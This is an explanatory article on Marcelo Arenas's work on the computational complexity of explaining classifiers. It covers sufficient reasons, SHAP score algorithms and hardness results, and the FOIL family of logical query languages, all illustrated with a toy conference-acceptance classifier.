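# Marcelo Arenas on the Computational Foundations of Explainable AI

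## Who Arenas is and what it means to compute an explanation

Marcelo Arenas is a computer scientist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile who works on databases, logic and explainable AI. Explainable AI is the study of methods for showing why a machine learning model gave a particular answer, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan application. Arenas works in a branch called formal explainable AI, whose researchers want explanations that come with a mathematical guarantee. Within this branch, he mostly studies how much computation it takes to explain a model's decision. He and his co-authors have found fast algorithms for some combinations of model and explanation, and have proved that none exist for others unless a widely held conjecture of computer science is false.

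### Career and public statements

Arenas's *Curriculum Vitae* of August 2026 lists him as a professor in the university's computer science department and its Institute for Mathematical and Computational Engineering. He is also a principal investigator at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), which he directed from 2018 to 2023. He was a visiting researcher at the database company RelationalAI from August 2023 to July 2024, and a paper from January 2025 still lists the company among his affiliations.

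He came to explainability from database theory. He wrote his doctoral thesis (Toronto, 2005) on the design of XML data, and in 2016 he shared a ten-year award for a paper on SPARQL, a query language for data on the web. The Association for Computing Machinery elected him a Fellow in 2024 for "contributions to the foundations of data management". In much of that earlier work, he asked what users can express in a query language and how long a computer needs to answer their queries. In the explainability papers, he and his co-authors ask much the same questions about classifiers.

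Pablo Barceló, a colleague at the same university, co-wrote nearly all of the main papers. Leopoldo Bertossi, who was already writing with Arenas in the 1990s, and Mikaël Monet of the French institute Inria joined them for the work on SHAP scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to a decision. Bernardo Subercaseaux of Carnegie Mellon University worked with Arenas on logical query languages for models and on explanations that hold with high probability. Most of these papers list their authors alphabetically, which puts Arenas first. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) lists them in random order. Being listed first therefore doesn't indicate who led the work, and credit for each result goes to the whole group.

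Most of what Arenas has said about AI is in technical papers and talks, but his website also has a set of Spanish slides for a general audience, *La Inteligencia Artificial y el Desafío de su Explicación* ("Artificial intelligence and the challenge of explaining it"). The slides use cases that went wrong to illustrate the challenge of explaining an algorithm's result. In one, the chest X-rays with COVID-19 came from adults and the ones without it came from children, so it is unclear what the algorithm had learned to detect. Another case is a tool that predicts which students will drop out. According to the slides, universities have used it to press students to leave before a deadline in order to improve the institution's figures. Arenas also sat on the Chilean government's committee for a national AI policy from 2019 to 2021.

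### A small classifier

Arenas and his co-authors mostly study Boolean classifiers. A Boolean classifier takes a fixed list of features, each with the value 0 or 1, and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). An instance is an input with a value for every feature. Real data often includes numbers, such as ages and prices, that have to be turned into yes/no features before the theory applies.

At the AAAI conference in 2021, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, introduced a toy classifier for papers submitted to a conference. It has four features: the paper follows the guidelines (fg), it has a deep theoretical result (dtr), it has a new framework (nf), and it has nice applications (na). The classifier accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both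 a new framework and nice applications. In symbols:

fg ∧ (dtr ∨ (nf ∧ na))

One way to write this classifier down is as a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching diagram of tests, one feature per test, with no feature tested twice on the same path and an answer at the end of each path (a leaf). Here the tree runs as follows:

- Test fg. If it is 0, reject. If it is 1, go on.
- Test dtr. If it is 1, accept. If it is 0, go on.
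- Test nf. If it is 0, reject. If it is 1, go on.
- Test na. If it is 1, accept. If it is 0, reject.

With four features there are 2⁴ = 16 instances, and the classifier accepts 5 of them. These are easy to count from the tree. One accepting leaf comes after the tests fg = 1 and dtr = 1, which leave two features free, so 2² = 4 instances reach it. The other comes after tests on all four features, so only one instance reaches it.

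The same classifier can also be written as a linear model, or perceptron, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are 1, and accepts when the sum reaches a threshold. Here the weights can be 3 for fg, 2 for dtr, and 1 each for nf and na, with a threshold of 5. A paper that breaks the guidelines can score at most 4. A paper that follows them needs 2 more points, which it can get from dtr alone or from nf and na together. Not every classifier has both a convenient tree and a linear form. Arenas, Baez and colleagues, in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, recall that no polynomial-time procedure turns linear models into decision trees unless P = NP. The form in which a model is given therefore matters, and complexity results always apply to a class of models written in a particular way.

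### Sufficient reasons

Suppose the classifier accepts a paper with all four features at 1, and the paper's author asks why. One natural answer is a few of its features that were together enough for acceptance, whatever the values of the others.

The papers make this exact with partial instances, in which some features are undefined, marked by ⊥. With the features in the order fg, dtr, nf, na, the partial instance (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) describes a paper that follows the guidelines and has a deep result, and leaves the other two features undefined. A completion is any instance obtained by filling in the undefined features, so this partial instance has four completions, and the classifier accepts all of them. A sufficient reason is a set of an instance's feature values that fixes the classifier's answer whatever the other features are, so {fg, dtr} is a sufficient reason for accepting the original paper.

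The set {fg, nf, na} is also a sufficient reason, since a paper with those three features gets in with or without a deep result. It is *minimal*, meaning that no smaller set inside it is a sufficient reason. Without fg, the paper might break the guidelines, and without nf or na, it might lack both a deep result and one of the two features needed to make up for that. The set is not *minimum*, which means having the fewest features of any sufficient reason, because {fg, dtr} has only two. No single feature is enough, so {fg, dtr} is a minimum sufficient reason. For decision trees, finding a minimal sufficient reason is easy, but finding a minimum one is hard.

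Finding a minimal reason in a decision tree is easy. To test whether a set of feature values is sufficient, an algorithm removes every branch that contradicts those values and checks whether all the remaining leaves have the same label. It starts with the full instance, which is always a sufficient reason for itself, and tries to drop the features one at a time. It leaves a feature out for good if the remaining set is still sufficient, and keeps it otherwise. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed is still needed after other features are dropped.

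The result depends on the order in which the procedure tries to drop features. If it starts with nf and na, it ends with {fg, dtr}. If it starts with dtr, it can drop that feature because nf and na make it unnecessary, but it then can't drop any others and ends with {fg, nf, na}. Nothing in the procedure shows that a shorter reason exists. Finding the minimum with certainty may require searching through sets of features, and with 100 features there are about 75 million sets of five and 17 trillion sets of ten.

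### What counts as affordable

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially, such as 2ⁿ. Going through all the instances takes exponential time. It takes 16 steps for the conference classifier and about 10³⁰ for a classifier with 100 features.

Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard or #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard") problems, though nobody has proved it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

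NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Finding an assignment of 0s and 1s that makes a logical formula true is NP-hard, but modern programs for this task, called SAT solvers, often finish quickly on the formulas that come up in practice. In *A Data Management Approach to Explainable AI*, the paper for his keynote at the database theory conference PODS, Arenas (2024) would like explanations to be computed in polynomial time where possible. Because some explanation tasks are inherently hard, he would still accept a method that makes a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. This seems reasonable, although it relies on experience with solvers, and no theorem guarantees that the next formula will be easy.

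The time it takes to compute an explanation is separate from whether people find it useful. How long a program needs to find a smallest sufficient reason depends on the classifier and the definition, and is the same for every reader. Usefulness varies by reader and has to be measured in experiments with people. A program could return the full instance as a sufficient reason almost instantly, but the author would learn nothing from it.

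The papers connect the two through the size of an explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for a person to take in. Miller was writing about the limits of memory and judgement, not classifiers, so the number is a rough guide at best. They also cite more recent experiments in which shorter explanations served people better. If that is right, minimum sufficient reasons are worth some computing time. But the shortest reason may not be the best one for every reader. An author who doubts her own theorem would rather hear about {fg, nf, na}, because it shows that the paper would be accepted even if the theorem were wrong. Arenas leaves open how a system should present an explanation and how much detail different users need.

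### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

People who work with machine learning often say that decision trees and linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet, Jorge Pérez and Subercaseaux, writing without Arenas, proposed a way to make such statements precise. They fix an explanation query, such as "what is a minimum sufficient reason for this decision?", and count a class of models as more interpretable if the query is computationally easier to answer for that class.

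The three kinds of model differ in how hard that query is to answer, according to Subercaseaux and colleagues' summary of the 2020 results. It is tractable for linear models, and the conference classifier shows why. The paper with all four features scores 7 and needs 5, so it can lose 2 points. Dropping the features with the smallest weights first removes nf and na, worth one point each, and no other feature can then be dropped. This leaves {fg, dtr}, the minimum. Sorting the features by how strongly they support the answer works for every linear model, so there is no need to search through sets.

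The problem is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-hard) for neural networks. It combines an outer search for a small set of features with an inner search for a completion that would change the answer. The inner search is quick in a tree, where it only requires checking the leaves, but hard in a neural network. For neural networks, computer scientists do not expect even a polynomial number of calls to a perfect SAT solver to be enough for the whole task.

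So far this agrees with the common opinion about neural networks, though it may surprise people who think of trees as the most transparent models. But the order of trees and linear models reverses when the query is to count the completions of a partial instance that the classifier accepts. This problem is tractable for decision trees, where one adds up the counts at the leaves, as in the count of 5 above, but #P-hard for linear models. SHAP scores and explanations that hold with high probability both depend on counts of this kind.

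Model classes can therefore be ranked by interpretability only with respect to a particular query. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2024) criticizes existing analyses for depending on the particular queries chosen. It instead studies a whole language of queries at once, an approach that began with FOIL, the logic that Arenas and four co-authors proposed in 2021.

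A related point, usually called "no silver bullet", recurs throughout the Arenas papers. No single kind of explanation is always best, and users may need to combine several. For example, the conference classifier rejects a paper that follows the guidelines and has a new framework but has no deep result and no applications. The minimum sufficient reason for the rejection has two features, dtr = 0 and na = 0. The smallest change that would get the paper accepted alters only one of them, by adding either a deep result or applications. A programme chair checking the rule needs the reason for the rejection, while an author deciding what to do before the next deadline needs to know the change.

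## When SHAP scores can be computed efficiently

SHAP scores measure how much each feature contributed to a classifier's answer, which a sufficient reason does not show. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced them in 2017, and they are now among the most widely used explanations in machine learning. They adapt the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the classifier's answer as the winnings.

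### What the score measures

Suppose a paper has all four features at 1, and someone learns them one at a time, in a random order. After each step she computes the probability that the classifier accepts the paper, treating the features she doesn't yet know as coin flips. The probability starts at 5/16, because the classifier accepts 5 of the 16 instances. If she learns fg first, it rises to 5/8. If she then learns dtr, it rises to 1, and learning nf and na doesn't change it. If she instead learns nf and na next, it rises to 3/4 and then to 1, and learning dtr doesn't change it.

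A feature's SHAP score is the average change it makes over all possible orders. For a classifier M with n features, an instance e and a set S of features, let φ(S) be the share of instances that M accepts among those that agree with e on S. The score of a feature x is then

SHAP(M, e, x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ φ(S ∪ {x}) − φ(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain x. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before x. A positive score means that the feature's value pushes the classifier towards acceptance, and a negative score means that it pushes towards rejection.

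Computing the sum directly takes exponential time. With 100 features there are 2⁹⁹ sets S, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and each φ(S) is an average over a number of instances that can be just as large.

### Circuits that make counting easy

In 2020 Lundberg and colleagues claimed that their algorithm TreeSHAP computes SHAP scores for decision trees in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues could not fully follow the proof because it gave too few details. In their AAAI 2021 paper, they proved the result for decision trees over yes/no features and extended it to deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits, a much larger class of models.

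A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes the features as inputs and ends in a single output. It is *decomposable* if the inputs of each AND gate share no features, and *deterministic* if no two inputs of an OR gate can be true at once. The formula for the conference classifier, fg ∧ (dtr ∨ (nf ∧ na)), breaks the second rule, because a paper can have a deep result as well as a new framework and applications. A small change repairs it:

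fg ∧ (dtr ∨ (¬dtr ∧ nf ∧ na))

The classifier is the same, but the two sides of the OR now exclude each other.

Any decision tree becomes such a circuit in linear time. A test of x turns into (x ∧ one subtree) ∨ (¬x ∧ the other subtree). The two sides cannot both be true, and no subtree tests x again. The class also includes these formats:

- OBDDs, or ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs of yes/no tests in one fixed order, where different paths can share later tests.
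- FBDDs, or free binary decision diagrams, in which the order can differ from path to path as long as no path repeats a test.
- d-DNNFs, which are deterministic and decomposable circuits with NOT gates only directly on the features.

The general circuits can be exponentially smaller than any decision tree or FBDD for the same classifier, so the theorem covers classifiers that would be too large to write out as trees.

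### The algorithm on the conference classifier

The algorithm groups instances by how many features they share with e, which avoids the sum over sets. To score nf for the all-ones paper, it fixes nf at 1 and, for each k from 0 to 3, counts the accepted settings of the other three features that agree with e on exactly k of them. It then does the same with nf fixed at 0.

It finds these counts by working upwards through the circuit and keeping a list of counts at each gate. The list for dtr is (0, 1), meaning no accepted setting with zero agreements and one with one agreement. The gates combine the lists as follows:

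- **NOT:** subtract each count from the total number of settings with that many agreements. The list for ¬dtr is (1, 0).
- **OR:** add the two lists. Since the circuit is deterministic, no setting gets counted twice. Both inputs must cover the same features, so the algorithm first adds any missing feature to an input as a free choice, with the list (1, 1).
- **AND:** for each way of splitting k agreements between the two inputs, multiply the counts, then add up the products. This works because the inputs share no features, so any setting of one can go with any setting of the other.

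When nf is 1, the right side of the OR becomes ¬dtr ∧ na, whose list is (0, 1, 0). The left side is dtr with na free, whose list is (0, 1, 1). Adding the two lists gives (0, 2, 1), and taking the AND with fg gives (0, 0, 2, 1). When nf is 0, only the left side can be true, and the final list is (0, 0, 1, 1).

Computing the score requires weighting these counts. An accepted setting that agrees with e on ℓ features is counted once for each set S of k features chosen from those ℓ, so its weight is C(ℓ, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of ℓ. For k = 1 and nf at 1, this gives 2 · 2 + 3 · 1 = 7. The table lists all the totals, and dividing the difference between them by 2⁴⁻ᵏ gives a change in probability.

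| k | Accepted, nf = 1 | Accepted, nf = 0 | Total, nf = 1 | Total, nf = 0 | Difference ÷ 2⁴⁻ᵏ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the products gives 1/64 + 1/48 + 1/48 = 11/192, or about 0.06. The same procedure gives 11/192 for na, 27/192 for dtr and 83/192 for fg. Following the guidelines (fg) has by far the highest score, which makes sense because the classifier accepts no paper without it.

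If the instance has nf = 0, the subtraction is reversed. The conference paper makes this depend on the classifier's answer, C(e) = 1, but it should depend on the feature's value, e(x) = 1. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) state the condition correctly in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, a longer version published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. They also score an example paper that has every feature except a deep result. The classifier accepts it, but the missing deep result gets a score of −9/64.

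The journal version also has a faster algorithm, whose running time grows with the size of the circuit times the square of the number of features, and it allows features with more than two values.

Both versions also cover *product distributions*, in which each feature has its own probability of being 1, independently of the others. These probabilities can greatly change the scores. If 90% of submissions follow the guidelines, instead of the 50% assumed so far, the score of fg falls from 0.43 to 0.09, because learning that a paper follows them now adds little information.

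Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved a more general theorem at about the same time. For any model with independent features, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. Their method computes that average n + 1 times, each time with slightly different feature probabilities, and solves a system of linear equations to recover the sums for each size of S. Arenas and his co-authors acknowledge that this theorem covers their main positive result, since averages are easy to compute on deterministic and decomposable circuits. Their own algorithm is more direct because it gets the counts from the circuit itself, without solving equations.

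### Why hard counting means hard scores

In any order, the changes in probability add up to the difference between the final probability, which is M(e), and the initial one, which is the share of all instances that M accepts. The SHAP scores are averages of these changes, so they have the same sum. Rearranging gives the number of accepted instances:

accepted instances = 2ⁿ · ( M(e) − sum of the SHAP scores )

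For the all-ones paper, the scores add up to 132/192 = 11/16, and 16 · (1 − 11/16) = 5, which matches the number of accepted instances. A fast way to compute SHAP scores therefore also gives a fast way to count the instances a model accepts, so computing the scores is #P-hard whenever the counting is.

The circuits therefore need to be both deterministic and decomposable. Any circuit can be rewritten without OR gates, since "a or b" is equivalent to "not (not a and not b)". A circuit with no OR gates is automatically deterministic, so every Boolean circuit can be made deterministic with only a small increase in size, and counting the satisfying assignments of deterministic circuits that need not be decomposable is #P-hard. Removing the AND gates instead gives the same result for circuits that are decomposable but need not be deterministic.

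The argument also applies to linear models, since counting is #P-hard for them, but the hardness comes from very large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in the conference classifier, a program can go through the features in order and keep only the running total, which amounts to a small OBDD. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) gives a similar hardness proof for Shapley values in a game based on the knapsack problem, where the numbers can also be exponentially large.

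The result also depends on what the model outputs. Van den Broeck and colleagues list linear regression, which outputs the weighted sum itself, among the easy cases. For logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability, computing SHAP scores is #P-hard even when all instances are equally likely.

### Approximating and comparing scores

Some counting problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. For example, a fast randomized algorithm can estimate the number of instances that satisfy a DNF formula to within any chosen percentage error. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c). But the journal version proves that no such algorithm exists for the SHAP scores of DNF formulas unless NP = RP. RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly, and most computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP.

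A short proof shows that SHAP scores are hard to approximate for DNF formulas. Take a DNF formula F, add a new feature x, and consider the classifier "F or x" on an instance with x = 1. If F is always true, x never affects the output, so its score is exactly 0. Otherwise its score is positive. An estimate within 50% of the true score must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so we could use it to decide whether F is always true, which is as hard as any problem in NP. That question is trivial for formulas without negation, so they need a longer proof. It uses the hardness of approximating the largest clique in a graph to show that approximation is also hard for these formulas, even with at most two features in each AND.

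Finding out only which of two features has the higher score is no easier. With up to three features in each AND and no negation, a fast randomized algorithm for this comparison would again imply NP = RP.

These results are about percentage error. Sampling random orders still gives an estimate within a fixed distance of the true score, such as 0.01. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Beyond Shapley* for a family of scores that includes SHAP. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for fg, whose score is 0.43, but it can hide the sign of a very small score or the order of two close ones.

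### Correlated features and other versions of the score

The positive results so far assume that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing SHAP scores can be intractable without this assumption. In a *naive Bayes* distribution, one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. Computing SHAP scores is then NP-hard even for a model that just outputs the value of one feature. It is #P-hard if the distribution is the list of instances in a data set, although a single pass over that list gives the model's average output.

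Other kinds of correlation are easier to handle. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) gave a polynomial-time method for computing SHAP scores for decision trees when the features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before it.

Another option is to change the score. The version defined above is *conditional* SHAP, in which the known features affect the expected values of the unknown ones. If papers with deep theorems rarely have applications, learning dtr = 1 makes na = 1 less likely. *Interventional* SHAP ignores such links and draws the unknown features as if nothing were known. The two versions are identical when the features are independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found that for decision trees and a data set of instances,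 the interventional scores can be computed in polynomial time, while computing the conditional ones is NP-hard. The difference between the versions also explains the confusion over TreeSHAP, which computes the interventional version, according to work that Marzouk and de la Higuera cite.

Companeetz and colleagues study *asymmetric* Shapley values, which use only feature orders that put causes before their effects. If the naive Bayes network also describes the causes, these scores are exactly as hard to compute as ordinary SHAP scores with independent features, so they are easy to compute for decision trees.

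For more complex models, changing the score helps less. The 2025 comparison of SHAP versions found that the scores are easy to compute for groups of trees when the model adds up their outputs, but hard when the trees vote on a class, even with independent features. For neural networks, even *baseline* SHAP, the simplest version, which fills in unknown features from one fixed reference instance, is hard to compute. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied what makes networks hard, using binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The scores can be computed in polynomial time if the network's width is bounded, but remain hard to compute for networks with a fixed number of layers.

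### Whether exact scores are good explanations

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP scores regardless of how efficiently they can be computed. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they argued that even exact SHAP scores can misrepresent which features are relevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) continues this criticism.

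The conference classifier has a mild form of the problem. For a paper with every feature except a new framework, the only minimal sufficient reason for acceptance is {fg, dtr}, so nf and na are irrelevant. Yet their SHAP scores are −11/192 and 5/192, respectively.

Conversely, a relevant feature can have a SHAP score of 0. Consider a classifier with three features: two reviewers' votes and the paper's track, which determines whose vote counts. The paper is on the first reviewer's track, and both reviewers voted to accept. The track is relevant because it forms a minimal sufficient reason together with the first vote. But its SHAP score is 0. Learning the track after only the first vote raises the probability of acceptance from 3/4 to 1, while learning it after only the second vote lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. These changes cancel out, and in all other orders learning the track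 doesn't change the probability.

Researchers have proposed some of the other versions of SHAP partly in response to criticism of this kind. Switching to interventional SHAP would not help in either example, since the features are independent and the scores stay the same. A better defence is that the score is meant to measure a feature's average effect on the probability of acceptance, not relevance in this sense, and the track has no effect on average. That is reasonable, but it limits how people can use the scores. For example, an auditor who sees a score of 0 for an applicant's gender cannot conclude that gender played no part in the decision.

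### Compiling other models into circuits

Few people train a deterministic and decomposable circuit directly. Arenas and his co-authors suggest translating, or *compiling*, other models into such circuits and running their algorithm on the result. Other researchers have compiled Bayesian classifiers, binary neural networks and random forests this way. In 2023 Bertossi and Jorge Leon compiled a binary neural network and used the algorithm to compute its SHAP scores.

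Arenas and colleagues warn that compilation can require a lot of computation, and for some models this is unavoidable. Counting accepted instances is #P-hard for neural networks in general but easy for these circuits, so a fast compiler that worked on every network would make a #P-hard problem easy. In the worst case, the compiler takes exponential time or produces an enormous circuit. However, it only has to run once per model, so a bank that compiles its loan model successfully can then explain every decision in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. For networks too large to compile, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives provable upper and lower bounds on the exact scores.

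## Logical languages for questioning a model

Sufficient reasons and SHAP scores each answer one fixed question, and researchers have had to find separate algorithms for them. In a 2021 NeurIPS paper, Arenas and colleagues proposed a language in which users can write their own questions about a model. The idea comes from databases, where users describe the data they want in a declarative language such as SQL and the system works out how to find it. In the paper's example, a bank analyst loads a model that decides on loans and asks whether it would accept anyone who is married and has no children, and the system answers yes.

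The main argument for such a language is the "no silver bullet" point, since it lets users combine and adapt explanations as they need. A language based on logic has the further advantage that every formula has an exact meaning, so a correct answer is provably true of the model. Many popular explanation methods only approximate the model, and their output can be wrong or need explaining itself. But the guarantee covers only the formula, so a user who writes something slightly different from what she meant will get a correct answer to a question she didn't intend to ask.

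### FOIL and its two predicates

The 2021 language is called FOIL, for first-order interpretability logic. Its variables stand for partial instances, and it has only two basic predicates:

- Pos(x) holds if x is a full instance and the model accepts it.
- x ⊆ y, or "x is filled in by y", holds if y agrees with x on every feature that x defines. For example, (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ (1, 1, 0, ⊥).

Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", ∃x ("there is an x") and ∀x ("for every x"). They can then define other notions, such as Full(x), which holds if x has no undefined features. Full(x) is short for ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y), meaning that only x itself fills in x.

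The analyst's question becomes ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x), where u is a partial instance describing the kind of person she has in mind. A user could set u to (⊥, 0, ⊥, ⊥) to find out whether the conference classifier accepts any paper without a deep result. The answer is yes, because it accepts (1, 0, 1, 1).

A longer formula expresses that y is a sufficient reason for the model's answer on x:

Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ∀z [ (y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → (Pos(x) ↔ Pos(z)) ]

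In words, x is an instance, y is part of it, and the model gives every completion of y the same answer as x.

Users can also check whether a decision depends on a protected feature, such as gender or age. Arenas and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected features would overturn it, and a model biased if it makes at least one biased decision. FOIL can express both definitions, which helps the auditor of the previous section, who could not tell from a SHAP score of 0 whether a feature mattered. In the example where both reviewers voted to accept, changing the paper's track would not overturn the decision. That decision is therefore not biased with respect to the track, but the model is, because the track decides the outcome when the reviewers disagree. Arenas and colleagues say that this definition misses many other forms of unfairness. A lender's model could pass the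 test for ethnicity and still use postcodes that reveal it.

FOIL cannot express the SHAP score itself, because it has no way to count completions or to go through all sets of features.

### A hard question about simple models

For a model with n features, the variables of a FOIL formula range over 3ⁿ partial instances, which is 81 for the conference classifier and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a model with 100 features. A practical algorithm therefore has to use the model's structure, and how well this works depends on the kind of model. To find out whether a decision tree accepts at least one input, a program only has to look for an accepting leaf. For a formula in CNF (an AND of ORs), the same question is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

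Arenas and colleagues focused on decision trees and OBDDs, where this basic question is easy, and found a short query that is NP-hard for both. The query is whether a given partial instance has an accepted completion that is also stable, meaning that changing any single feature would not change the model's answer. For the conference classifier, the answer is always no, because any accepted paper would be rejected if it broke the guidelines.

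Checking whether one instance is stable takes only n tests. The hard part is choosing the completion. To see why, take a CNF formula with three variables or their negations in each clause, and build a tree that begins with one switch per clause. If all the switches are at 1, the tree accepts. At the first switch that is at 0, it instead tests the three variables of that clause and accepts if they satisfy it. In the partial instance, all switches are at 1 and all variables are undefined. The tree accepts every completion, and changing a variable makes no difference. But changing a switch to 0 makes the tree test its clause, so a completion is stable exactly when its variables satisfy every clause. The tree needs at most eight short paths per clause, so a fast algorithm for the stability query would also solve the satisfiability problem.

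Anyone can follow such a tree from the root to a leaf and see how it produces a decision. The result concerns a different kind of understanding, which requires comparing many possible inputs.

### Ways back to polynomial time

One remedy is to restrict the queries. If a formula uses only ∃ or only ∀, a program can evaluate it in polynomial time on decision trees and OBDDs. The analyst's question about loans has this form. But formulas that use only ∃ cannot express Full(x), which many useful queries need.

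Arenas and his coauthors therefore defined a richer fragment, ∃FOIL⁺, with Full, AllPos(x) and AllNeg(x) as built-in predicates. AllPos(x) holds if the model accepts every completion of x, and AllNeg(x) holds if it rejects every one. The matching fragment with ∀ can express both sufficient reasons and minimal sufficient reasons. Whether all of ∃FOIL⁺ is tractable for a class of models depends on just two queries. The first is to decide, given partial instances x, y and z, whether x can be filled in, without contradicting y or z, so that the model accepts every completion of the result. The second is the same with "rejects" in place of "accepts". Both are tractable for linear models and NP-hard for decision trees and OBDDs. Finding minimum sufficient reasons is likewise easier for linear models than for trees. Some individual queries in the fragment are still easy for trees, including the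 check that a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

One can also restrict the models and allow every FOIL query. This works for OBDDs that are complete, meaning that every path tests every feature, and whose width stays below a fixed bound. The width is the largest number of nodes that test the same feature. The conference classifier has a complete OBDD of width 3, because after any number of tests a paper is in one of at most three states: certain to be accepted, certain to be rejected, or undecided. Many trees have no such OBDD, and some have no OBDD of polynomial size.

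Arenas and colleagues also built a prototype and tested it on 24 decision trees with between 10 and 350 features and up to 1,000 leaves. They ran 60 random queries on each tree, on a personal computer with 2 GB of memory. Queries took 0.213 seconds on average, and none took more than 2.5 seconds. The number of features affected the running time most. These times are good for a weak machine, but the prototype handles only purely existential and purely universal queries, so the test covered only the fragment that the researchers had already proved tractable. In a second test, they wrote 20 queries in an SQL-like syntax about a model of school pupils' grades, and each took less than a second.

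### The limits of FOIL

At the KR conference in Hanoi in November 2024, Arenas and colleagues presented a follow-up, *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, which identifies two serious problems with FOIL. FOIL cannot express some important questions, and some of the questions it can express are far too hard to answer.

FOIL cannot express that a sufficient reason is minimum, even for decision trees. Suppose a tree's features form two blocks, and the tree accepts an instance if all the features in at least one block are 1. If every feature is 1, each block is a minimal sufficient reason. Both are also minimum if the blocks have the same size, but only the first is minimum if the second has one more feature. Arenas and colleagues prove that any given FOIL formula fails to distinguish these two cases once the blocks are large enough. A formula can count up to some fixed number, so FOIL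 can express that {fg, dtr} is smaller than {fg, nf, na}, but no single formula can compare sets of every size.

The other problem is that FOIL queries on decision trees reach every level of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with NP, and each further level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every". Above the first level, computer scientists do not expect a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver to be enough. This rules out Arenas's fallback for hard explanation tasks, which was to use a SAT solver for the difficult part.

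### Three replacements for decision trees

The 2024 paper solves the first problem by adding a predicate, x ⪯ y, which holds if x has at most as many defined features as y. The rest of the design limits where users can write ∃ and ∀.

In the basic language, DT-FOIL, quantifiers over parts of the model range only over the nodes or accepting leaves of the tree. Each node represents the partial instance given by the tests on the path to it. The conference tree has nine nodes, so a program checks 9 cases instead of 81. These quantifiers are enough to define AllPos(x), because the tree accepts every completion of x exactly when all the leaves compatible with x are accepting. Formulas that only compare partial instances, without mentioning the model, can still use quantifiers freely. Every DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time, so the language cannot express minimum sufficient reasons unless P =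 NP.

Q-DT-FOIL adds one block of unrestricted quantifiers, which must be all ∃ or all ∀. A user can then express that y is a minimum sufficient reason by requiring that y is a sufficient reason and that no z with fewer features is one. A program can check any such claim with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver. Finding a suitable y can be harder than checking one, because the search puts "there is a y" in front of "for every z", which brings back the switch between quantifiers that the language was meant to avoid.

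OPT-DT-FOIL solves this with a minimum operator. A query has the form min[φ, ρ], where φ is a DT-FOIL formula for the kind of explanation wanted and ρ is an order that determines which explanations count as smaller. The query for a minimum sufficient reason for an instance u is

min[ SR(u, x), y ≺ z ]

Here SR(u, x) means that x is a sufficient reason for u, and y ≺ z means that y has fewer defined features than z. For the paper with all four features, the computation could run as follows:

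1. The program calls the SAT solver to find any sufficient reason, and the solver returns (1, ⊥, 1, 1), which is {fg, nf, na}.
2. The program looks for a sufficient reason with fewer than three features. The solver returns (1, 1, ⊥, ⊥), which is {fg, dtr}.
3. The program looks for one with fewer than two features. The solver reports that none exists, so {fg, dtr} is the answer.

Each round removes at least one feature, so a model with n features needs at most n + 1 rounds. Arenas and colleagues prove that the number of SAT calls stays polynomial for every order the language allows.

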